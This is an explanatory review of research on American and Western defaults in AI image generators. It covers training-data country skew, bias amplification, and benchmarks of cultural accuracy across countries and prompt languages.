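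People from 11 of the countries also rated images from three open models. The United States came first with 3.96 out of 5, followed by Brazil with 3.61 and Nigeria with 3.53. France scored 3.09, Spain 3.03 and Iran 2.52. The Global North advantage that Malakouti and colleagues describe comes almost entirely from the United States in these ratings. Without it, a simple average of the scores is 3.12 for France, Germany and Spain and 3.08 for the seven Global South countries. The models seem to be especially good at American scenes. The order of the other countries is uncertain because each image had only two raters and there were only one or two activities of each type.

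Celebrations were among the activities the models drew worst, while concerts and meals were among the best. This makes sense because a concert looks similar in most countries, whereas Nowruz, the Iranian new year, involves particular objects and customs. Festivals are therefore hard to draw correctly even when the prompt names both the event and the country.

The clichés that the models exaggerated most at celebrations were local ones:

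| Country | Exaggerated details in celebrations |
|---|---|
| Mexico | Mexican flags, sombreros, cut-paper bunting |
| Germany | Gothic cathedrals, half-timbered houses, Alpine hats |
| Iran | Giant domes, traditional robes, minarets |
| United States | Oversized flags, suburban houses, cowboy hats |

The other countries' celebrations could still include American details that this list misses. To build it, the researchers asked a language model for stereotypes of each country, then checked whether those stereotypes were more prominent in generated images than in real photographs. A cowboy hat at a German festival would have counted only as another unexpected detail.

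*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) provides better evidence on flags. Zhao and Liu generated 396 images in September and October 2025, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 subjects and three models. The models were GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). Four AI models counted the political symbols in each image, such as flags and government buildings, and the cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing and religious architecture. They also rated flag prominence from 0 to 4.

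Flags scored an average of 2.13 in images of the United States and 1.83 in images of the United Kingdom, but 0.31 for France and 0.19 for Germany. The average was below 0.10 for China, India and Japan. Those three scores would have been higher if the models had been putting American flags into the scenes, so naming the country avoided at least this American detail.

Festivals differed more between Western and non-Western countries than almost any other subject, while cities hardly differed. Festival scenes from the five Western countries averaged 3.13 political symbols and 4.38 cultural ones, compared with 0.18 and 6.80 for the other seven countries. Scenes of named festivals outside the West therefore tended to include a lot of traditional decoration, much like the traditional dress that Alsudais found in images of ordinary activities.

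Zhao and Liu conclude that the models favour the English-speaking world, but the images of Australia, which had few political symbols, don't fit that conclusion. They also didn't compare the images with real photographs, and some of the difference may be accurate because flags are common at American celebrations. The significance test for festivals also seems to overstate the evidence, since it treats 36 images as 144 observations, apparently by counting each of the four AI models' ratings separately. The difference in symbols is large enough to take seriously, but the exact strength of the evidence is unclear.

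### Can a named country still come out looking Western?

The largest of the three studies found both poverty clichés and Western-looking suburbs, depending on the model. For *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used four open models to generate 160,000 images of ten everyday things, such as a car, a stove or a plate of food, in each of 16 countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered questions about each image and rated, from 1 to 5, the wealth it showed and the condition of the main object.

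Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, with an average wealth rating of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Across the models, 77% of the cars in images of Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in images of the United States had a paved one. Gemini's wealth ratings correlated fairly well with those of local people (0.76).

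But the models disagreed sharply about the same prompt. These are the results for "a photo of a house in Nigeria":

| Model | Wealth | Condition | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | Poor, badly maintained rural house |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 | Well-kept house on bare earth |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 | Large, polished suburban house |

FLUX.1-dev drew much the same house for India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with several storeys, a porch and a neat lawn. The researchers say these houses often resemble "Western suburban affluence". They don't call the houses American, although a porch and a lawn would suit an American suburb. This is the clearest sign in the larger studies that a Western look can persist even when the prompt names another country.

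A newer model can avoid the poverty cliché without becoming more accurate. The real photographs in the comparison set showed rural, suburban and urban Nigerian houses, and none of the three models in the table came close to that range.

*GeoDiv* also puts a number on variety. For each question about an image, such as the type of road, the researchers worked out how evenly a model's images were spread across the possible answers:

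diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the images are spread across those answers. Suppose the only answers are "paved" and "unpaved". The score is 1 if half of the roads are paved and 0 if all of them are. A split of 85% to 15% scores about 0.53.

Averaged over all measures of variety, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.43 and FLUX.1-dev 0.32, with the two other models in between. The newer models' pictures looked better but were less varied. For the appearance of the objects themselves, real photographs scored 0.60 and generated images 0.44.

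A generic-looking scene may still be accurate. When Gemini rated how strongly images from six countries, including India, Japan and Mexico, reflected the local culture, real photographs averaged 1.87 out of 5, compared with 2.66 for FLUX.1-dev and 3.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ordinary chairs and stoves often look similar around the world, so images that make each one obviously Mexican are exaggerated. Gemini's ratings matched those of local people less closely on this question than on wealth, so the scores are only a rough guide.

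### Does it help to ask again?

Someone who gets an American-looking festival might ask the model to correct it. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this by asking each of five editing models, five times in a row, for an image representing a particular subject in a particular country. Seventeen people with inside knowledge of the countries rated the results for quality and cultural accuracy.

The ratings fell by about 55% for Nigeria and 54% for the United States, but by less than 20% for Kenya. The repeated editing seems to have damaged images in general. If it had pulled scenes towards the United States, the American images should have held up best, but they were among the worst. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was an exception and barely changed the images. CLIP's scores for how well the images matched their prompts rose slightly on average, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the damage.

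The team also asked two editing models to change whole scenes into a national style, such as "Nigerian" or "American." When the target was a country other than the United States, the people often kept their original skin tone and features, and the result often looked like a drawing or painting. American versions remained photographic. The word "style" may lead models to produce a painting, but it seems to have had much less of that effect for the United States. *Exposing Blindspots* gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happened.

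### Which part of the United States do the images show?

The American default is also a narrow version of the United States. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) prompted FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for street-view photographs of every US state, every state capital and "USA". They generated 150 images with each model for each of these 101 prompts, then measured how much each place's images differed from the "USA" images. The measure compares both the average image and the variety around it, and a lower number means a closer match.

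| Model | Closest state to "USA" | Distance | Farthest state from "USA" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | New Jersey | 332 | Hawaii | 2,595 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Illinois | 414 | Arizona | 3,353 |

Illinois and Minnesota were among the five closest states for both models, while Hawaii and Arizona were among the five farthest. The models had learned something about the distant states, though. When the prompt named them, FLUX.1-schnell grouped Arizona with Nevada, New Mexico and Utah, which share its desert landscape. This regional variety largely disappeared when the prompt said only "USA".

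Beneduce and colleagues call the result a metropolitan stereotype, which fits many of the places but not all. California and Florida are highly urban, yet they were among the five states farthest from FLUX.1-schnell's default, while the closest capitals included the fairly small cities of Little Rock and Jackson. The default may depend as much on climate and vegetation as on city size, which would explain why places with palm trees or cacti are far from it.

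Some American towns came out looking foreign. FLUX.1-schnell gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gave Olympia, Washington, ancient Greek-style buildings. The towns' names are probably the reason, since Frankfort resembles Frankfurt, Montpelier resembles Montpellier in France, and Olympia shares its name with the site of the ancient Olympic Games. An association with a better-known place abroad can evidently outweigh the American default for a small town.

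This narrowness may help explain why Americans gave the default images only 3.35 out of 5 in the 2023 survey. A street that looks like Illinois is a poor match for someone in Honolulu, though a participant in Tokyo might call it typically American.

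## How heavily does the training data lean towards the United States?

Among English training captions that name a place, nearly half name the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The United States alone probably accounts for about 30%, although it has only around 4% of the world's people. But most captions name no place, and nobody knows how many of the pictures they describe are American. It is also unclear how far generators exaggerate the skew by favouring whatever is most common in the data.

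Most of these figures come from the caption study that Basu and colleagues published in February 2026. It was the first large-scale count of the countries represented in the public datasets used to train image generators.

### From a caption to a country

The researchers examined the English captions in Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. Re-LAION is a reissue of the LAION collection with links to potentially illegal material removed. LAION says it removed a few dozen million links, including harmless ones taken out along with the rest. That is a tiny part of the original, so the removal can't have changed the mix of countries much, and the results should also apply to the data behind early versions of Stable Diffusion.

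The study covers 20 everyday subjects, including houses, kitchens, roads, lakes and flags. For each subject, the researchers searched each collection and drew up to a million captions containing the word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out the place name in each caption, if there was one. The researchers looked up each name in GeoNames, a database of places, and retrieved the ten closest matches. Gemini used these matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country. The rest of the caption can show whether "Cambridge" is in England or Massachusetts, and whether "Buffalo" is a city or an animal.

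Finally, the researchers discarded pictures that didn't show the subject, since a caption with the word "house" may describe the people inside one. Crowd workers labelled roughly 600 pictures per subject, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels to filter the rest.

The method seems to be accurate. On 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries in the hand labels. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tuvalu. Africa's low share is therefore unlikely to be due to Gemini missing African place names.

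### How much of the data is American?

Across the three collections, 48.0% of the captions that name a place refer to places in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. In Re-LAION's English captions, 15 countries account for 77.2%.

The 48.0% combines three countries, but the study's other figures give a range for the United States alone. North America as a whole averages 37.8% across the three collections, so the American share must be lower than that. The United States also has the largest share of the three countries, so it must account for at least a third of the 48.0%, or 16%. Its share is probably much closer to 37.8%, because near 16%, Canada would appear about as often as the United States.

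The US share is similar in OpenImages, an older collection. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 32% of OpenImages pictures with a known location came from the United States. OpenImages is mainly used to train software to recognise objects, so this is only a rough check.

How often a country appears in the captions correlates strongly with its gross domestic product (GDP), at about 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Re-LAION, the correlation is much weaker for population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). A country seems to need both a lot of people and a lot of money to be common in the data. The United States' share of about 30% is high for its population but not far above its share of the world's GDP, which is about a quarter.

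Basu and colleagues also compared Re-LAION with the real world for eight subjects, using statistics such as the number of households or the length of the road network. They counted a country as over-represented if its share of the captions was more than 1.5 times its real share. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few pictures. Some of these statistics are crude. For mountains, the researchers used a country's average elevation, which is a poor measure of how many mountains it has.

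The averages hide big differences between subjects:

| Subject in Re-LAION's English captions | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 68.8% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| Lake | 59.1% | 22.7% | 10.3% |
| Kitchen | 57.2% | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Flag | 47.5% | 25.5% | 13.8% |
| Jewellery | 32.1% | 19.9% | 39.6% |
| Road | 27.4% | 42.0% | 17.1% |
| House | 22.0% | 60.8% | 9.9% |

Surprisingly, less than a quarter of the house pictures with a named location come from North America, and most come from Europe. British property websites are a likely reason. One of the study's sample captions is "4 bed detached house for sale in Southfields, Rochester", and a site with thousands of such listings could raise Europe's share of house pictures without affecting the figures for lakes or flags.

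Caption language changes the mix of regions even more than the subject does. In Re-LAION, South America's share rises to 26.4% in the Spanish captions, and Asia's rises to 70.4% in the Japanese captions and 92.6% in the Hindi ones. The web evidently has plenty of pictures from these places, even if English-only collections leave most of them out.

### Do more pictures mean more variety?

A country could have thousands of pictures in the data that all look much the same. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains:

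Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

To calculate the score for N pictures, software rates how similar each pair is, from 0 to 1, puts the results in a table with N rows and N columns, and divides every number by N. The λs are the eigenvalues of this table. They add up to 1 and show roughly how the set divides into distinct kinds of picture. The score ranges from 1, when all the pictures are identical (one λ is 1 and the others are 0), to N, when they have nothing in common. For two pictures with a similarity of 0.5, the λs are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75.

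Norway and Mexico show why this is worth measuring. The sample included 715 Re-LAION pictures of Norwegian roads and 274 of Mexican ones, but the Norwegian pictures scored 8.82 and the Mexican ones 13.98. Most of the Norwegian pictures showed a road in a landscape, and their captions were largely about mountains, scenic views and bridges. The Mexican pictures included more people and cars, and their captions mentioned subjects such as the police and migrants.

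More variety doesn't necessarily make the pictures more representative. Many of the Mexican captions seem to come from news reports, so a model trained on them could associate Mexico's roads with police and border crossings. A model trained on the less varied Norwegian pictures could learn a different cliché, that every road in Norway runs through mountains.

Countries with more pictures usually had more varied ones, but not always. Averaged across all 20 subjects, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety was 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp.

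A large amount of data doesn't guarantee varied output either. The researchers found 30,818 American kitchens in the relevant part of Re-LAION and 144 Moroccan ones, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which learned from LAION's English captions, to generate kitchens in each country. The American kitchens scored only 1.67 for variety, so the model was drawing nearly the same kitchen each time. The Moroccan kitchens scored 2.52, partly because some of the pictures didn't show a kitchen.

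The team also checked how much of the variety in the real pictures appeared in the generated ones. A fair proportion of the generated pictures resembled some real picture from the same country, but almost none of the real pictures resembled a generated one. The model had learned to produce a few believable scenes and left out nearly everything else. Some of this gap may arise because the prompts gave only a subject and a country, while real captions often include more detail. The researchers tried to limit this problem by including only those real pictures that had short captions.

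### What can't the captions show?

The study's biggest gap is that over half of the captions in each of the three collections name no place. In Re-LAION, the share of such captions ranges from 12.8% for islands to 87.9% for toilets.

Only 17% of Re-LAION's kitchen captions name a place, and 57.2% of those kitchens are in North America, so the captions identify only about 10% of all the kitchens as North American. If every kitchen without a named place were also in North America, the share would be about 93%. The true share is probably between these extremes, but the captions alone can't show where.

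Pictures whose captions name no place may also have the most influence on what a model draws by default, because the prompt "a kitchen" is closer to the caption "Kitchen and dining space" than to "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary".

Software can't yet fill this gap by identifying the country from the picture. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a program that guesses where a photograph was taken, on pictures whose captions did name a place. It chose the right country for 55% of the pictures of roads, but only 20% of those of kitchens and 10% of those of jewellery. Commercial models may do better, but the researchers judged them too expensive to run on so many pictures.

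A place name in a caption also doesn't prove that the photograph was taken there. One of the example captions that name a place is for a "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag", which could be hanging on a wall anywhere. This matters less for mountains and lakes, which can't be moved.

The study provides no direct evidence about festivals or breakfasts, because the researchers left out festivals and food, which take such different forms in different cultures. A picture of Holi may have a caption that doesn't include the word "festival", so a count based on that word would miss it. For the same reason, a model could learn a lot about Holi from the training data without learning to associate it with the prompt "a festival".

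The companies behind DALL-E and Imagen keep their training data secret, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial models. The leading countries are much the same in all three public collections, which suggests that another English-language collection would look similar. But DataComp and LAION both came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

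Counting captions may also become less useful as developers replace the original captions with AI-written ones. A caption generated from the picture alone will describe a kitchen's cupboards and countertops but usually won't mention that the kitchen is in Calgary. A caption count would then miss that the picture is Canadian.

### Do the captions predict which countries people recognise?

If the mix of countries in the data determines a model's defaults, residents of the countries that appear most often in captions should recognise the default images. This holds for the United States, which appears most often in the captions and had the highest rating in the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues.

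The United Kingdom and India don't fit this pattern. The United Kingdom is second in the captions, while India ranks only fifth for houses and sixth for flags in Re-LAION, yet people in India rated the default images much higher than people in the United Kingdom did. All Asian countries together, including India, China and Japan, account for 16.7% of the captions.

India also came second for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the public LAION dataset, so the secrecy of DALL-E 2's training data can't fully explain India's rank. India's large population doesn't explain much of it either, because population correlates only weakly with how often a country appears in the captions.

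India could have a larger share of the pictures whose captions name no place, or of pictures of subjects that the caption study didn't cover. Asia has 30.4% of the wedding dresses and 39.6% of the jewellery, so Indian weddings and festivals may be much more common than Indian houses. The ratings also may not reflect where the pictures came from, because a dusty road photographed in Texas might look familiar to someone in Rajasthan.

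DALL-E 2's default houses also match Re-LAION poorly. They looked much more like home to people in the United States and Canada than to people elsewhere. If DALL-E 2's training data resembled Re-LAION, one would expect them to look British, or at least European. Either OpenAI used a different mix of pictures, or pictures of houses with no named location are much more American than those with one.

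The caption counts are therefore good evidence that the data leans towards the United States, but they are a poor way to predict which other countries a model's default images will resemble.

### Do generators exaggerate the skew?

Even if the United States has only 30% of the pictures, a generator could produce mostly American scenes by favouring the most common kind of picture. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four countries have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the training pictures of festivals. Squaring each share, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, exaggerates the differences.

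| Country | Share of training pictures | Share squared | Share of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1,600 | 53% |
| B | 30% | 900 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 400 | 13% |
| D | 10% | 100 | 3% |

Country A now has more than half of the festivals, and D has almost none. A started with 4 times as many pictures as D and ended up with 16 times as many. This effect is called sharpening. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and no one has shown that generators treat countries this way. But most generators use a setting called guidance, which could cause sharpening because it makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and reduces their variety.

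Sharpening could turn a modest American lead into a dominant one, but it never changes the order of the countries, so it couldn't move India ahead of the United Kingdom.

The best-known test of whether generators exaggerate their data is about gender and jobs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in LAION and two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. They also generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Software then estimated the percentage of women in each set. They defined amplification as:

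amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. In the paper's example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. The training images are 25 points away from an even split and the generated images are 40 points away, so the amplification is 15 points.

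The average across all occupations was 12.57 points, but this is weaker evidence that the model exaggerates than it looks, because the training captions were very different from the prompts. The prompts never mentioned gender, while people often mention it in a caption when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. It is fairer to compare the prompts with captions that don't mention gender.

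The gap shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

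When prompted with captions from its training data, the model reproduced that data's balance of men and women almost exactly. This comparison slightly understates how much the model amplifies gender imbalance, because many captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always followed them. When captions didn't state gender, the model amplified the imbalance by 2.05 points, which is still small.

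One of the occupations, president, bears directly on American defaults. The prompt "A photo of the face of a president" often produced an American head of state. The model followed the part of the data that resembled the prompt. The closest captions were ones like "Portrait of President George H. W. Bush", and most of their pictures showed world leaders, often American presidents. The model seems to exaggerate the data if its output is compared with a random sample of all captions containing "president", which included the heads of a local business association, a basketball team's operations and India's cricket board.

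Similarly, someone in Ohio who posts a picture of a kitchen or festival for other Americans has little reason to write "United States" in the caption, while a travel photographer in Morocco probably would name the country. Pictures with no named place could therefore be more likely to be American than pictures with one. In that case, a model could draw American kitchens by default without exaggerating its data. The opposite is also possible, because stock photographs come from all over the world and often have no place in their captions.

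The evidence on gender isn't entirely one-sided. Even after both adjustments, Seshadri and colleagues found 8.72 points of amplification when the prompt asked for "A portrait photo of" someone in a given job, compared with 1.11 when it asked for "A photo of the face of" someone in that job. They also left out occupations in which the skew changed direction between the training data and the output. They mention that Friedrich and colleagues, who selected training pictures by how well they matched the prompt instead of by caption, did find amplification in Stable Diffusion.

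In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues found a close link between counts in LAION and the gender bias of models trained on it. This is strong evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't show whether models exaggerate the skews in that data. If a model doubled every skew, the data would still predict the model's bias perfectly.

No one seems to have run the equivalent test for countries, which would compare the pictures generated for "a festival" with the training pictures whose captions are most similar to that phrase. These captions rarely name a place, so people would have to judge the location from the pictures. That would be manageable with 500 pictures per subject, as in the gender study. If the festivals in the training pictures were mostly American, the data alone could explain the default. If they came from a wide range of countries, the model or its developers must have narrowed the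 range.

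## Do the models lack knowledge of other cultures, or fail to use it?

Both problems occur, and which one matters more seems to depend on how specific the request is. Image generators can often draw a scene that looks Japanese or Turkish, but they tend not to unless something in the prompt points to that culture. They also get many specific dishes, garments and buildings wrong, even when the prompt names them.

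The two problems need different solutions. If a model never learned what a festival looks like in Ghana, its developers need more pictures of Ghanaian festivals. If the model did learn this but still draws an American-looking festival by default, more pictures may not help much, and a better text encoder or a few more words in the prompt might be enough.

In the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues, the jump in Japanese ratings once the prompts named Japan already pointed to unused knowledge.

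### A noun with and without a culture

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers collected 7,932 web pictures from 15 language groups, including Arabic, Thai, Polish and Portuguese. They gave each picture two captions, one with only a noun phrase, such as "box made of metal", and one that added a cultural modifier, such as "people wearing Chinese clothes". They then translated the captions into the local language and used the captions from a held-out fifth of the pictures as prompts.

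They ran the prompts through AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, two research systems from 2023 and 2024 that accept several languages. Two AI models then classified each picture, without access to the prompt, as one of the 15 cultures or "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of pictures they matched to the right culture.

Adding the modifier to the nouns raised AltDiffusion's score from 23.05% to 44.54% and PEA-Diffusion's from 21.65% to 35.62%. The models could therefore draw a recognisable local version of many things they had drawn generically. But even with the modifier, more than half of the pictures didn't look like the right culture, so the results don't show that the models' knowledge is complete.

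The score also rewards pictures for being recognisable as from a particular country, which isn't the same as being accurate. A plain metal box is a good response to a Turkish request for a metal box, yet it counts as a failure unless some ornament identifies it as Turkish. Experts removed stereotypes from the reference pictures, but a generator could still raise its score by producing a stereotyped picture.

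English isn't one of the 15 languages, and the judges had no American option, so an American-looking kitchen and one with no identifiable origin would both count as misses. Shi and colleagues describe the noun-only pictures as culturally neutral or biased towards English, but their score can measure only the loss of local detail.

### Where is the cultural signal?

The researchers then looked for the part of each model that handles culture. A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and in each layer it calculates how much attention to pay to one word when representing another. For every layer *l*, they compared prompts with and without a modifier:

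ΔCA(*l*) = average of [CA(with modifier, *l*) − CA(noun alone, *l*)]

CA is the average attention between the modifier and the noun. Prompts with and without a modifier will almost always differ in CA, because a prompt without one has no such attention to measure. The useful result is that the difference peaked in one layer of each model, the 16th in PEA-Diffusion and the 14th in AltDiffusion.

Next, they applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer. This is a small network that splits the layer's activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper calls these features neurons. The researchers scored each one by multiplying how often it was active by how strongly:

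score = frequency × average strength

A hypothetical feature that is active for 80% of the Japanese prompts, with an average strength of 0.5, would score 0.4. The researchers kept the top few features for each culture and dropped any that also responded strongly to nouns alone. The remaining features differed from culture to culture.

The researchers checked that they had found the right features by switching those features off and rerunning the prompts with modifiers. PEA-Diffusion's score fell from 35.62% to 7.65%, about what a judge would get by guessing. When they switched off the same number of random features instead, it fell only to 33.04%. AltDiffusion's score fell from 44.54% to 12.04% with the identified features off, but only to 42.45% with random features off.

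These features clearly carry much of the cultural signal. But the masking test can't show whether knowledge is missing or unused, because a model that no longer responds to the word "Japanese" will stop drawing Japanese scenes whatever information it has about Japan. The comparison with random features is also too easy to pass. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are off for any given prompt, so switching off random ones will often change nothing. A fairer comparison would have switched off equally active features unrelated to culture.

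### What happens when the signal is stronger?

Strengthening the features is more informative than removing them. For prompts with only a noun, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of the matching culture's features by about 7 or 8, without changing the model. In a separate experiment, they added a small module to the key layer and trained only that module on their pictures.

| Prompt and treatment | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
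|---|---|---|
| Noun alone | 21.65% | 23.05% |
| Noun alone, culture features amplified | 33.91% | 30.06% |
| Noun alone, key layer trained | 36.63% | 32.66% |
| Noun with modifier | 35.62% | 44.54% |

Amplification achieved nearly 90% of the modifier's gain in PEA-Diffusion, but only about a third in AltDiffusion. Random versions of the two treatments made little difference, with changes between −2.67 and +0.69 points.

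The amplification result is the study's best evidence of unused knowledge, because the model received no new pictures. Multiplying a feature that is completely off has no effect, so a Turkish prompt for a metal box must already have activated some of the Turkish features, but too weakly to affect the picture much.

The evidence from training the layer is less clear-cut because the training used new pictures. However, the part of the model that produces images stayed fixed, so the training probably changed when the encoder triggers a Turkish look more than it added information about what Turkish things look like.

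A developer still has to choose which culture's features to activate when a user asks only for "a festival". When the researchers used the same English prompt and starting noise, activating the Chinese, Italian or Ukrainian features produced pictures in visibly different styles. This is much like adding "Chinese" or "Italian" to the prompt. Stronger amplification also brings the pictures closer to what the paper calls the culture's prototypical features, which could easily be clichés.

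The effect was weaker on 100 captions from outside the collection. Amplification raised PEA-Diffusion from 15% to 22% and AltDiffusion from 15% to 20%, and some of that gain could be chance because there were so few captions. Layer training did better, reaching 35% for PEA-Diffusion and 32% for AltDiffusion.

Shi and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis with several kinds of support, not a proof. Both models are also old. The location of the features depends on the text encoder, so repeating this work on a newer generator with a different encoder would require a new search. Outsiders can't run that search on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret.

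### Things the models get wrong even by name

A prompt that names both a dish and its country is about as clear a cue as a user can give. If the picture is still wrong, the model is more likely to lack knowledge of the dish than to be failing to use it.

In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) built a test of this sort called CultDiff. It covers 50 buildings, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. The prompts follow a fixed pattern, as in "An image of Hanfu from Chinese clothing, realistic". The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Three people from each country then compared a sample of the pictures with real photographs and rated them from 1 to 5.

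FLUX.1-dev's pictures for the United States and the United Kingdom got the highest ratings for matching their descriptions in all three categories (buildings, food and clothing). The lowest averages were 2.28 for Azerbaijani buildings, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing. On this scale, 1 means "not at all" and 2 means "slightly", so the model mostly failed to draw Korean dishes named in the prompt.

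The ranking of countries is much less reliable than these individual failures. Bayramli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the countries they class as overrepresented and the rest. China, one of the overrepresented countries, came last in all three categories for how closely Stable Diffusion XL's pictures resembled real ones. This might be because English-language collections leave out many Asian pictures. But only three raters, all Chinese, judged the Chinese pictures, so the scores may also be low because those raters were strict.

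*CuRe*, a benchmark by Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), covers more countries and measures how much detail a model needs in the prompt. It includes 300 cultural items from 64 countries, in six groups such as food, fashion and celebrations. The researchers started with a prompt that gave only the item's name, then added its country and its category.

For example, given only the name "banku", a kind of dumpling from Ghana, the model drew a bank. When the prompt added Ghana, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, and the result looked like a generic dumpling to a Ghanaian.

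Adding description to a prompt can help show whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. If the image then includes correct details that the description didn't supply, the model must have known them. The picture of banku contained a dumpling because the prompt asked for one, but it had little that was specific to Ghana, which suggests that the model lacked the knowledge.

The results varied even within one subject. DALL-E 3 drew diyas, small clay lamps, correctly from a short prompt. Its pictures of a jebena, a type of Ethiopian pottery, didn't resemble pottery, even though the prompt named Ethiopia. Adding more description to the prompt helped with a Greek amphora, although some details were still wrong.

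Rege and colleagues turned the idea into a score:

help needed = 0.5 + similarity with category − similarity with name only

"Similarity" is how closely the model's pictures of an item resemble its pictures of the item's category, such as dumplings. When the prompt gave only the item's name, similarity was 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumplings, and 0.49 for banku. If adding the word "dumpling" raised both to 0.85, pierogi would score 0.52 and banku 0.86, which means that the added word helped far more with banku.

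This score is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the user study, its correlation with people's ratings of how closely the pictures resembled real ones was between −0.30 and −0.38 for the two newer models and about zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5. One likely reason is that the score compares pictures of banku with a generic dumpling, so a model could score well without having learned what makes banku different.

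People's own ratings are more useful. For each country, three people who identified with its culture rated the pictures from 1 to 5:

| Question | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be found in your country? | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.99 |
| Does it resemble real pictures of the item? | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| Is it a picture of the named item? | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.53 |

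A public ranking based on side-by-side comparisons implies that people would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures to Stable Diffusion 1.5's about 93% of the time. Yet the newer model scored only about 0.3 points higher on these questions. The pictures had become far more attractive but not much more accurate about other cultures. However, the prompts seem to have contained only the item's name, so some of the low ratings may be due to the model not recognizing the word rather than a lack of relevant training pictures.

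These findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, who tested only whether a picture had the general look of one of 15 large cultures. A model can learn enough from pictures of Japan to produce a Japanese look on request without learning what a regional dish looks like. Depicting a festival probably requires knowledge of both the general look and the specific details, since paper lanterns may make a street look Japanese without showing any particular festival. That would fit the poor results for celebrations in the study by Malakouti and colleagues.

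### Does the language of the prompt matter?

When prompted in a language such as Finnish, older models often produced cultural clichés. The user might have expected a more Finnish picture or the same picture an English speaker would get, and either would have been more helpful.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, short for "Surface over Semantics", tested what happens when the language and the content of a prompt point to different cultures. Their prompts asked for a person, woman or man of 171 cultural identities. Native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages, and the researchers ran them through seven models. One prompt, for example, asked in Finnish for a German person. They scored each picture as follows:

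SoS = similarity to the named culture − similarity to the prompt language

The first part compares the picture with the average of all pictures of Germans, whatever the prompt language. The second compares it with the average of all pictures from Finnish prompts, whatever the nationality. If the similarities were 0.70 and 0.75, the score would be −0.05, which would mean the language had more influence than the word "German".

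The average was negative for six of the seven models, with the lowest at −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. Small numbers are expected here because pictures of people have a lot in common. On 450 pictures, the score agreed with the majority of three human judges 74% of the time, or 79% without the English prompts.

Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion showed a strong pull from at least two languages. They define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations had to qualify, however weak the pull. The pictures are more convincing evidence. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and trees appeared in over 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from them. Over 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush".

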